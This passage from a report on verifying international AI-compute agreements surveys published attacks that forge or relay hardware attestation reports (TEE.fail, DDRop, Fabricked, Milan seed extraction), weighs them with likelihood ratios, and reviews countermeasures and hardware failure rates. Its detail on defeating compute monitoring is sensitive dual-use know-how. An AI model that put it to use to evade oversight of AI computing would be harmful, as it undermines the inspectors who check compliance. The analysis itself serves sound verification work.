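Chuang and colleagues then used their forged Intel reports to get around Nvidia's GPU attestation. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed the check while the workload ran without any protection. They showed this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in Intel's confidential virtual machines. Both the Intel and Nvidia reports would have appeared valid to a verifier. MITRE's rule linking the nonces in the two reports would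 not expose this, because the forger can pass the right nonce to a GPU anywhere.

The GPU's report would still identify the other GPU, so the inspectorate could detect an unregistered one by checking the report against its list of declared keys. This check would not detect a declared GPU that sat idle in protected mode while the real work ran on other chips.

The TEE.fail interposer only records traffic. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report building one that makes a memory module ignore chosen writes, so that the CPU later reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it doesn't verify that data is current. The parts cost $159 per device at a quantity of ten, excluding design and assembly. Fitting the device takes a few minutes of physical access to the server. The rest of the attack runs in software and requires control of the server's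 host software. The researchers say theirs is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date system using TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The DDRop team showed two ways to use this against TDX. In the first, they switched another party's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host copy its memory, and then restored it so that its attestation status looked the same as before. This worked only in TDX's default mode. In the second, they started their own virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved program. Intel's trusted firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement, even in the stricter optional mode. The first attack is the greater threat to a cloud customer,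 whose data it exposes, while the second is the greater threat to an inspectorate, because a dishonest prover could use it to forge the report of its own virtual machine.

In this demonstration, DDRop yields no key that works on other servers, so each false report has to come from a tampered server. In the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster, parts for one device in each of the 1,250 servers would cost about $199,000, a small fraction of the price of the chips. But an inspector who opened a server might find the device, whereas an attacker can remove a TEE.fail interposer after extracting the key.

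### Breaks that need only control of the software

*Fabricked*, published in April 2026, describes an attack that requires no physical access to the hardware. AMD's server CPUs consist of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, which start-up firmware from the motherboard's maker helps to configure. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, so a separate secure processor on the CPU checks its work. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the secure processor did not check that the configuration was locked, so altered firmware could leave the table that protects confidential virtual machines in an unsafe state while the start-up procedure appeared to succeed.

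On a Zen 5 server, researchers started an altered virtual machine and obtained a report with the measurement of the approved one. This worked every time. They could also turn on debug mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation, which took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials and which the virtual machine could not detect. The report is then accurate when the chip signs it, but the operator can change the program in memory afterwards.

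The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, now catalogued as CVE-2025-54510. The researchers had no suitable motherboard for testing older generations, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. They could not test Intel's equivalent because Intel publishes too little about it, so it remains unclear whether Intel's processors have a similar weakness.

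Two more attacks on the same internal network followed in 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026), on a website about this family of attacks, describes one from September that also needs only software. The attack passes the secure processor's start-up checks while leaving important memory protections off, so the host can then read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. According to XCA, BreakFAST also led to forged attestation and to debug mode. Verifiers can't rely on AMD's Fabricked update alone, because researchers soon found other ways to attack the same component.

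### The root key of AMD's Milan processors

AMD expected that somebody would eventually extract a key from old firmware, and designed its attestation keys to limit the damage. Each firmware release has a security number between 0 and 255. The chip derives its attestation key from a root seed in its fuses by hashing the seed repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. In simplified form:

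seed for version 11 = the root seed, hashed 244 times

seed for version 10 = the root seed, hashed 245 times

The seed for version 10 is the hash of the seed for version 11. Because nobody can reverse the hash, an attacker who breaks into version 10 can't sign as version 11. Once the owner updates and the verifier stops accepting version 10, the stolen key is useless. The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.

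The scheme fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to change the firmware stored on the motherboard, both of which any data centre operator has. The attack exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed without technical detail in 2021. AMD introduced mitigations that year, but an operator can reinstall older firmware.

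With the seed, Shen and Qin could forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions the chip had never run. For example, a forged report could show that the chip had installed the Fabricked update for Zen 3, Milan's generation, when it had not. AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with their own key, but the chip receives that key through a channel protected by the versioned key, so the companies' key has the same weakness.

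In January 2026, Shen and Qin told AMD about the flaw that makes the attack possible. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, then published a security brief. In April, Shen and Qin reported that they had extracted the seed itself, and their code is public. Each Milan chip has its own seed, so a forger must extract one from every chip whose identity it wants to use. In a dispute, that is a small obstacle for a prover who owns the chips.

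### A genuine report from the wrong machine

Attestation can also mislead an inspector when no chip has been broken. Suppose an inspector opens an encrypted connection to server A and asks for a report. A's operator forwards the inspector's challenge to server B, which runs approved software, and sends back B's report. The signature is valid, the challenge matches and the firmware is current. The inspector has verified B but is still connected to A and receives A's records.

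The usual defence is to tie the report to the connection. A confidential virtual machine can add a short value to its report before the chip signs it. If that value is the hash of the public key that protects the connection, the inspector can check that the machine in the report and the machine at the other end use the same key. A simple relay then fails because A doesn't have B's secret key.

But the defence assumes that B's key stays secret, and TEE.fail has shown how keys can be extracted from protected memory. The defence also doesn't ensure that the inspector reaches the intended server. If A and B both run approved software, a connection that the operator diverts from one to the other may still pass. The report therefore has to match the intended server's declared key as well as its approved software. An inspector can read that key during a site visit and require it on every later connection.

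### The cases side by side

| Break | Access and cost | Products affected | What a verifier would have seen | Fix and vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Hands on the server; under $1,000 | Intel Xeon from the 4th generation to Xeon 6; on AMD Zen 5, programs' keys but not the report-signing key | An Intel report with status UpToDate, and a genuine Nvidia report from another computer | No fix; Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
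| Fabricked, April 2026 | Control of host software and start-up firmware; no special equipment | AMD Zen 5 in the tests; updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | A valid AMD report with an approved measurement | Firmware updates |
| Milan root seed, May 2026 | Control of host software and stored firmware; no special equipment | AMD EPYC Milan | A valid AMD report for any firmware version, including the newest | AMD brief on the flaw that opens the way; an update can't make a copied seed secret again |
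| Mior, September 2026 | Control of host software; no special equipment | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | A valid forged AMD report | Reported to AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Minutes at the server, then control of host software; $159 in parts | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all on DDR5 memory | On Intel, a valid report with an approved measurement; the effect on AMD is more limited | No simple software patch; Intel and AMD call it outside their threat models |
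| Relayed report | Control of the server the client connects to; no special equipment | Attested connections that don't tie the report to the connection | A genuine, current report about a different machine | Tie the report to the connection's key and to a declared machine |

### Why vendors fix some breaks and not others

A threat model lists the attackers that a product should withstand. Intel's and AMD's include a host running hostile software but not someone who opens the server. AMD therefore treated Fabricked as a defect and produced updates. On the day TEE.fail became public, however, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel said that the new research did not change its earlier position. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential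 computing defenses* reports that both companies gave the same answer a year later.

Intel couldn't easily fix these machines even if it decided to. It told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs, and they expect interposers to remain usable for the foreseeable future. They attribute the weakness to Intel giving up some memory protection so that servers could encrypt as much as a terabyte. Its earlier SGX chips for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 MB.

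The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks suits commercial customers, who can reasonably assume that a large cloud company won't fit interposers to its own servers. Asad and colleagues even argue that attacks like TEE.fail confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. AMD has still narrowed the exclusion slightly. Its firmware now checks at start-up for the kind of memory manipulation that Wilke describes, and the attestation report records that the check took place.

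In a compliance dispute, the operator is the suspect, and it can open any of its servers at any time. DDRop lists government-compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach a machine, but a state that is itself the prover doesn't need to compel anyone.

Some blockchain networks have already faced this problem because they let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, and operators can make money by cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Since then, several projects have begun to accept only machines in data centres they consider secure, or only CPUs on an approved list. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, has designed a protocol in which both the chipmaker and the data centre's operator vouch for the machine.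 Flashbots also points to an Intel scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that addresses physical attacks.

These remedies depend on trusting whoever runs the building. An AI agreement can use them only if someone other than the prover vouches for the machines, such as inspectors who record each CPU's key and keep the servers under seal. A list of approved CPUs would add little without control over the building, since the prover could still extract the approved machines' keys.

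Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers, who may be the attackers, must learn of a software flaw before their customers do so that they can install the fix. Eight months passed between the researchers' report to AMD and publication, and the interval was four months for Milan's opening flaw. An AI agreement would face the same problem if the provers included cloud companies that receive early warnings from the vendor. The agreement could require the vendor to tell the inspectorate at the same time as the operators, although vendors may hesitate to share unpatched flaws with a foreign government.

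### How far the doubt spreads

If inspectors in the hypothetical cluster open a server and find an interposer, that server's CPU reports and the evidence about what software directed its eight GPUs lose their value for the whole period in which somebody could have fitted the device. The GPUs' own signatures are still sound. The device has no technical effect on evidence from the other 1,249 servers, but finding it gives the inspectors strong reason to open more of them.

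An attacker who extracts an Intel key can forge more than one who leaves an interposer in place, because the key can be used to sign reports anywhere. If the verifier accepts any machine that Intel has certified, the attacker could forge reports from a hundred servers that don't exist. All of those reports would depend on the same certified key, so a verifier who counted keys instead of reports would find only one machine.

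Fabricked and Mior put a whole product line in doubt, because every operator of an affected CPU could have forged reports while the flaw was open. A forged report has the same signature as a genuine one from the same chip, so the verifier can't tell from the reports which machines were compromised. From now on, it can require firmware that contains the fix. Doubt about the line then ends once operators have updated, at least until someone finds another flaw.

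Requiring the newest firmware works only if the version number in the report is true. On Milan, an operator who has copied a chip's seed can sign reports as the latest version while running old firmware, so a verifier can't tell that chip from an updated one. Further updates don't restore trust, because the operator can sign as each new version too. A careful verifier would have to stop relying on Milan reports from any operator it suspects, and either use evidence from outside the chip or ask for newer CPUs.

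### What revocation and new keys repair

Once a vendor revokes a key's certificate, appraisers that check the vendor's revocation list reject any report that depends on that key, wherever it was signed. Revocation works well when someone knows which key has leaked, for example because researchers published it or it turned up in two places. It does not help with leaks that nobody has noticed, and it leaves open how far to trust earlier reports from a revoked key.

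If a vendor revoked the certificates of every Milan CPU, attestation reports from honest operators would fail along with those from dishonest ones, because a revocation list doesn't identify who misused the keys. An agreement would need to specify in advance that such a failure is not a breach and how long the operator has to replace the hardware.

Replacing a stolen key works when the chip can derive a new one that the thief can't. AMD's versioned keys allow this after a flaw in old firmware, as long as the root seed has stayed secret. Replacement helps less on a machine open to interposers, because the operator can extract the new key in the same way as the old one. Chuang and colleagues had to observe only one signature with their interposer to recover an Intel key, so even frequent replacement would be a weak defence against someone who keeps the equipment at hand.

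| What the attacker has | Revoking the certificate | Updating the firmware | What would restore trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interposer in one server | Stops reports from that server | No effect | Removing the device, checking the server and controlling who can open it |
| One machine's Intel key | Stops forgeries with that key | No effect on the interposer's ability to take the next key | A new CPU in a building the prover can't enter alone |
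| A firmware flaw such as Fabricked | Unnecessary if the versions differ | Closes the flaw | The update, and a minimum version in the verifier's rules |
| A Milan chip's root seed | Stops reports from that chip, genuine or forged | No effect | A different processor |

### Whether anyone has used them

There is no public evidence that anyone has used these breaks to deceive a regulator. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign of its use outside research. There has also been little reason to deceive regulators this way, since no AI agreement yet depends on attestations.

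The lack of reported forgeries is still weak evidence that none have occurred, because a verifier logs a successful forgery as a valid report, and valid reports do not prompt investigations. The tools are also available outside laboratories, since researchers have published the designs for the DDRop interposer and working code for Fabricked and the Milan attack. To find out whether a prover had used them, an inspectorate would have to look for evidence outside the reports, such as an unfamiliar board in a memory socket, altered motherboard firmware, or one certified key being used for two servers.

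## How much weight an attestation can bear

A verifier can't tell a good forgery from a genuine report by looking at it, but it can estimate how often a valid report would arrive if the prover were honest and how often if the prover were cheating. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the report should move the verifier's opinion.

### What one valid report is worth

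Suppose an honest prover's server returns a valid report 99.5 per cent of the time, and a prover running unapproved software on its server manages to forge one 5 per cent of the time. These percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

likelihood ratio = 99.5 ÷ 5 ≈ 20

An honest prover is therefore about 20 times as likely as a cheating one to produce a valid report. The probability that this prover is cheating also depends on what the verifier believed beforehand. If intelligence and past conduct had led the verifier to put that probability at 1 per cent, the odds in favour of compliance were 99 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 20, using Bayes' rule, gives nearly 2,000 to 1, so the probability of cheating falls to about 0.05 per cent.

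Now suppose a new break lets the cheat forge a report 80 per cent of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.2, and the same valid report lowers the suspicion only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

| Chance that a cheat gets a valid report (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | A 1% suspicion becomes | A 30% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.001% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.2% | 8% |
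| 80% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 26% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 1% | 30% |

An ally of the prover might put the probability of a violation at 1 per cent before seeing the attestation report, while a rival might put it at 30 per cent. Even if they agree on the report's likelihood ratio, they can still end far apart because they started from different estimates.

The honest prover's failure rate has little effect on these results. If honest servers produced a valid report only 70 per cent of the time, the ratio of 20 would fall to 14. (Honest failures matter far more when a report is missing.) The forgery rate matters much more, and new information about it can change the weight of old reports. If a verifier cleared a prover in March on a 20-to-1 report, and learns in May that the prover could already have forged it, the verifier has to revise its conclusion.

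The ratio also depends on what kind of cheating the verifier suspects. The 5 per cent figure applied to a prover running unapproved software on the server that sent the report. A prover that runs its forbidden job in an undeclared building has no reason to tamper with its declared servers, so they return valid reports 99.5 per cent of the time, as an honest prover's would, and the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose the verifier thinks a cheat would use a hidden building seven times in ten and otherwise tamper with declared servers. A cheat would then return a valid report about 71 per cent of the time, and the ratio would be 1.40. Making forgery impossible would raise it only to 1.43, so the verifier would learn more by looking for undeclared buildings than by improving the chips.

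### Who could supply real figures

Data centre operators and chip vendors could use their own records to estimate how often honest provers fail attestation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is one source of such records, although the failure rate among paying customers may differ from the rate in a cluster under inspection. A trial in which both sides know that the prover is honest would give a better estimate, but Baker and colleagues say the field still lacks pilot programmes.

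The forgery rate is harder to estimate, because successful forgeries go unnoticed. Independent laboratories can attack the system and publish how often they succeed. Harack and colleagues suggest paying large prizes to anyone who finds a serious flaw in an openly developed design. These efforts show what public researchers can do, but a state laboratory may have found a flaw and kept it secret.

The 5 per cent is better understood as the verifier's estimate of the chance that this particular prover has a method that works. The success rate of a hired attacker would be the wrong number to use. Cankaya's working draft for MIRI on low-trust verification points out that a prover can rehearse on a copy of the equipment and use only the attacks that have proved reliable. A prover would not go ahead with a method that worked one time in twenty.

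That estimate should depend on who the prover is. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced groups outside government, and states with semiconductor laboratories, and expects that only states can carry out the most demanding attacks on chips. The same valid report could then have a ratio of 20 if it came from a smuggling company and barely more than 1 if it came from a state. Published attacks narrow the difference, since a small company with AMD's Milan processors can download working code for extracting their root seeds.

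### When many reports fail together

In the hypothetical cluster, 9,890 valid reports arrived on one day. If each had an independent ratio of 20, the verifier could multiply the ratios, and ten reports alone would give odds of about ten trillion to one, which no inspectorate should believe.

Forged reports aren't independent, because a prover that can forge one can usually forge the rest. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the prover has a break that works on every server, and that without one it has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the verifier about any single server. For one report, this gives the same 5 per cent as before. For ten reports, a cheating prover has a 4 per cent chance of getting them all past the verifier, so the ratio is about 24, and it can't exceed 25 however many servers report.

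Different companies sign a server's CPU and GPU reports, but TEE.fail defeated both. The two signatures would have been separate evidence only if the verifier had also checked that the GPU belonged to that server.

Buying CPUs from two companies is a more promising form of variety. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (Li, 2025) proposes that scholars run their published code in TEEs to prove that it gives the stated results. It recommends supporting both Intel and AMD so that a compromise of one supply chain doesn't invalidate everything. A cluster with 625 servers of each kind would keep half its evidence if one company's scheme were broken. But a prover who could break that scheme could run all its forbidden work on the affected servers, so the reports from the other half would do little to clear it. DDRop also showed that a single weakness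 in how CPUs protect memory from physical interference can affect both companies' products, though it did less damage to AMD's.

Ansari considers a deeper kind of common failure, in which a state inserts a back door while a chip is being designed, manufactured or packaged. Altering finished chips takes laboratory work on each one, whereas such a back door would be in every chip of the production run, and all their reports would depend on the same hidden flaw.

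### Better chips or no trusted chips

One answer to these weaknesses is better hardware. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor that would sit beside the AI chip and make verifiable claims about what it has done or will do. A secure enclosure would protect the device and disable it if someone tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie accept that existing commercial security features are likely to fall short, because chipmakers hurry products to market and design them for milder threats. For international use, they suggest that rival states develop a design together and justify each choice to one another, which would make it much harder for either side to add a hidden weakness.

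Aarne and Petrie also propose safeguards at the factory. An international body or the states themselves would watch production, keep staff from each bloc on site, and send the chips to randomly chosen testing facilities. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing, including detailed imaging of the chip. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With the 3,860 chips that a prover needed for a forbidden run in an earlier example, the chance of detection would be 98 per cent, assuming that the tests can identify a compromised device. Aarne and Petrie add that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which the sample would almost always miss.

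This approach produces the evidence where the computing takes place. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features could eventually give the smallest margins of error of any method they examine. If a flexHEG kept forgeries below one in a thousand, a valid report would have a likelihood ratio near 1,000, and outsiders who had watched its design and production would have some grounds for believing it.

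The main drawback is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chip-based measures of this general kind, and another four years for them to become widespread. Harack and colleagues note that checking a leading-edge chip during manufacture requires inspecting companies that guard their methods closely.

MIRI's draft takes the opposite view, that researchers should largely stop trying to make processors that two rival states can both trust. It cites researchers who built malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. It also points to nuclear arms control, where specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A processor that supervises an AI chip looks much harder to make trustworthy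 than an instrument for counting warheads.

In MIRI's scheme, each side would bring its own computers and trust nobody else's. Both sides' computers would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless their answers matched. The only parts that both sides would have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The equipment could fit around existing chips, ideally at less than 1 per cent of their cost. Guards, cameras and inspections would have to prevent anyone from rewiring it. The scheme is an untested proposal, which MIRI presents as the best current idea while asking readers to find its mistakes.

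The two sides are closer than they seem, because Aarne and Petrie also consider putting two supervising processors in each device, one from each bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. They concede that the part comparing the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trust, possibly nested enclosures from different blocs. MIRI puts the comparison in a guarded room instead. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can build a small sealed enclosure that a state can't open undetected in its own laboratory. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, the burden of proof lies with those who think it can be done. But those attacks were on commercial products whose makers had excluded physical attack from their threat models from the start, so they are weak evidence about a device designed to resist it.

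### When tamper evidence is enough

Ansari argues that both camps may be asking for more than a treaty needs. A security measure only has to make cheating cost a company more than complying. Against a state, it has to ensure that an attack leaves traces somebody can find later. The IAEA relies on this standard for nuclear material. Its seals and cameras can't stop a government from diverting uranium, but they make it hard to do so unnoticed. Harack and colleagues add that most tamper-evident measures also have a political advantage, because they reveal nothing about the prover's secrets.

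Part of Ansari's argument is that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible, even for a highly capable state. This is persuasive for attacks on the silicon, but several later attacks succeeded without touching it. They would be cheap to repeat across the hypothetical cluster, and TEE.fail would leave nothing in the server for an inspector to find once the attacker had removed the interposer. Inspectors can still detect tampering, but only from seals, cameras and entry records that were in place when somebody opened the server.

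### The comparison with existing procedures

Li defends TEEs on other grounds, arguing that they should be compared with the present system and its failings, just as society accepts cars despite accidents. Academic journals now rely on overstretched editors to rerun authors' code, and often exempt papers that use confidential data. In a pilot on two commercial clouds, running a paper's code in a TEE cost $1.35 to $1.80 on average, while one journal charges authors $79 per submission to fund its checks. Li thinks forging the result would take hardware skills far beyond those of a typical academic fraudster.

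Regulators now depend on compute figures that developers report themselves. A developer that is cheating can almost always claim compliance, so the likelihood ratio of a declaration alone is close to 1. An attestation with a ratio of 5 would be stronger evidence, even if researchers had found flaws in it. But if the attestation replaced visits by inspectors, the verifier might end up with weaker evidence than before.

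Li's reassurance about forgers applies less well to a prover that owns its data centre. In the academic scheme, the author rents a machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the paper. Li advises against letting authors use their own machines, partly because they could manipulate the hardware, and a prover with its own data centre has the same opportunity.

### Evidence that survives a forged report

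Additional evidence helps most when the trick that defeats the attestation doesn't defeat it too. Harack and colleagues give the arithmetic for two checks that a cheat could beat 20 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, the cheat beats both only 1 per cent of the time:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Suppose a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of beating one check and a 5 per cent chance of beating a harder one, an attestation. If the checks are independent, the cheat beats both 1 per cent of the time. If everyone who can beat the attestation can also beat the easier check, the figure is 5 per cent and the easier check adds nothing. If the checks are independent but a new break makes the attestation forgeable 80 per cent of the time, the cheat beats both 16 per cent of the time, and almost all the remaining protection comes from the easier check.

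MIRI's network-tap scheme copies the traffic on the fibre links between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device hashes the copy, both sides receive the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and computers in a guarded room rerun the work that should have produced that traffic. A forged attestation could name an approved program, but rerunning that program would still have to reproduce the traffic that crossed the fibre. Switching off the verifier's device would leave an obvious gap, so to hide forbidden work the prover would have to make the device record false hashes that fit an innocent explanation.

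Taps are better suited to finished models than to training. A few hundred chips can serve a model to users as a separate group, with the questions and answers crossing the tapped link. Large training runs exchange most of their data inside the cluster, so a tap at the edge records little of the computation. Tapping the much faster internal links may be possible, but MIRI lists this as an open question. MIRI also suggests an optional check in which the verifier fills the servers' memory with random data, then asks for samples of it to show that nothing else remains there. For a group of servers, this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. It would destroy an unfinished hidden model unless the prover had saved a copy elsewhere. The check would fail if the prover had disks or servers that the verifier didn't know about.

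Power meters record whether the chips were busy, which a valid attestation doesn't show, and a stolen signing key doesn't change their readings. But the readings are weak evidence of what kind of work the chips were doing. Ansari reports that programs using measurements of power, network traffic and processor activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cloud systems whose users were not trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against deliberate disguise. Ansari also found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, and without one a verifier can't calculate a likelihood ratio. If power-based detection wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary jobs, a data centre running 1,000 such jobs a month would have 50 false alarms a month.

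Inspectors can count chips, open servers and check the wiring. Harack and colleagues expect them to do a lot of this work when a site joins the scheme, then return at random times, when the prover changes its equipment, or when the verifier has a specific concern. If guards and cameras show that nobody has opened a server since its last inspection, the verifier can rule out TEE.fail and DDRop and give the server's attestations more weight. Attacks that require only control of the software would still be possible.

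Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work as three further layers of evidence. These need little or no new technology, and compromising a chip doesn't affect them. Their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues warn that a state can choose loyal staff, keep the rest ignorant, or threaten staff members' families.

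### Tying a report to a known building

Someone with a stolen Intel key can sign reports anywhere, so a verifier wants to know that a report came from a building where nobody could tamper with the server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flashbots design that adds this information.

The second signature comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software a machine loads at start-up and signs them with its own key. The design assumes that the cloud provider certifies this key, so a valid signature identifies a machine in one of the provider's data centres. Each confidential virtual machine also has a virtual TPM, whose records cover much of the same software as the Intel report. The protocol checks that the two sets of values match, which links the chipmaker's evidence about the software to the provider's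 evidence about the machine. The check would fail if a prover combined an Intel report from one computer with a TPM record from another.

The researchers built a prototype on Google's servers with Intel TDX. The method doesn't work on AMD's processors yet because they don't keep the running measurements it requires.

The design assumes that the data centre's operator has no motive to cheat, because tampering with its own servers would harm its reputation by more than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable when the prover is a cloud customer, such as a foreign company that rents chips under a limit on how it may use them. Suppose that customer could forge an ordinary report 80 per cent of the time, but under this design would also need the operator's help, which it would get 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a false report falls to 4 per cent, and the likelihood ratio rises from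 1.2 to about 25.

If the prover owns the data centre, it supplies the second signature itself and the ratio stays at 1.2, unless inspectors or a neutral company certify the TPMs and control the building. Rezabek and colleagues note that if the link between the two signatures fails, the verifier still has an ordinary attestation. That is of some use to a cloud customer, but of little use to an inspectorate that adopted the method because it no longer trusted ordinary attestations.

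### How certain the verifier has to be

No likelihood ratio is high enough for every purpose. Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and that states have to weigh certainty against time, cost and security risks. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty reached rather high certainty, but only after years of detailed negotiation and by concentrating on one kind of activity. Harack and colleagues think hardware-based checks can be adjusted more finely than checks based on people, because an agreement can make many separate measures more or less intensive.

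They also separate the quality of a check from how much it covers, and ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system monitors only 80 per cent of the prover's computing. They treat the answer as a political judgement, but the size of the gap can be estimated. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, 2,000 would be unmonitored. At 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could reach a ceiling of 10^25 operations in about 58 days. That gap is serious if the agreement forbids such runs altogether, but much less so if its purpose is to slow development by several years.

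A check can also discourage cheating without giving the verifier much confidence. MIRI borrows a rule from cryptography that adversaries who want to avoid being caught have no incentive to cheat if the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A cheat who can forge an attestation 80 per cent of the time is still caught 20 per cent of the time. That is enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught is more than five times the gain, even though passing would hardly change the verifier's opinion of the prover.

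The calculation has to use the prover's own estimate of its chance of being caught, and the prover knows whether it has a working forgery. A state that has tested a forgery may put its chance of being caught by the attestation near zero. Harack and colleagues recommend developing the checking equipment as openly as possible while keeping some of the tests secret. A prover can then study the equipment, but it can't rehearse for a test it hasn't seen or an inspection whose date it doesn't know.

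## Telling a hardware fault from evasion when attestations are missing

A prover that can't forge an attestation can still stop a chip from sending one and blame a fault. The excuse is plausible because hardware in large clusters fails every day. In the hypothetical dispute, the verifier holds 9,890 valid reports and has nothing from the other 110 chips. Before accusing the prover, it has to estimate how many chips would fail in an honestly run cluster, then look for evidence that only a real fault would leave.

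### Why honest chips fall silent

Broken hardware is the most obvious cause of missing attestations. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports what interrupted a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and GPU memory alone caused 23 per cent. Switches and cables accounted for 5 per cent, and server maintenance for 6 per cent.

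One bad part can also take healthy chips out of service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes an incident on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. An error in one GPU's control processor forced the operators to clear the whole server of jobs and restart it, which took 23 hours.

Software accounted for about as many repair tickets as hardware in a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 46 per cent of the tickets to software, 41 per cent to hardware, and 13 per cent to the building or its environment.

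Even a working chip can fail to produce an acceptable attestation report. According to Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), most attestation failures in the company's data centres come from bugs in software rollouts. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists other reasons, including expired certificates, network errors and firmware for which the checking tool finds no reference values. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also lists a firmware version that might make a GPU lose its connection to the CPU while starting in one of the protected modes that an agreement would require.

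The service that produces the reports can also stop. On 29 August 2025, an Intel component that signs reports failed on one server at Phala, a company that rents out confidential virtual machines. No virtual machine on that server could attest for 201 minutes, according to Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025). Phala's monitoring missed the fault, and its engineers learned of it from a customer 71 minutes after it began.

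Sometimes the vendor is responsible for a failed or missing attestation. Intel acknowledged that, because of an oversight in changes it made one May, its attestation service demanded a fuller update from some processors than they needed. Until the correction, planned for 8 August, an honest operator that had opted into the new requirements early could have received poor results for machines it had updated properly. Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, so an operator that overlooked the notice could have had its checks fail from that date. A data centre kept offline for security can't reach those services and needs another way to get their data.

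### How often large clusters fail

No operator appears to have published how often attestation fails in a fleet that nobody suspects of cheating. Google names the main cause of failures but gives no rate. A verifier can start from the failure rates of training clusters, although these leave out most vendor errors and many problems specific to attestation.

Researchers most often cite the 419 unexpected interruptions that Meta had in 54 days while training Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on up to 16,384 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for running AI clusters, repeats that figure and adds that 504 Nvidia B200 chips had 17 failures in 55 days in 2025. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported that 2 to 5 per cent of its hardware fails each month and that many failures need repair by the vendor.

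These rates are high because a cluster has so many parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes.

| Source | What the operator counted or estimated | Scaled to 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 419 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs | At least 4.7 a day |
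| Lablup | 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs | About 6 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 2.9 a day, with eight GPUs to a server |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs | 8 a day |
| IBM | Hardware failures of 2 to 5 per cent a month | 7 to 17 a day, if the percentage refers to chips |
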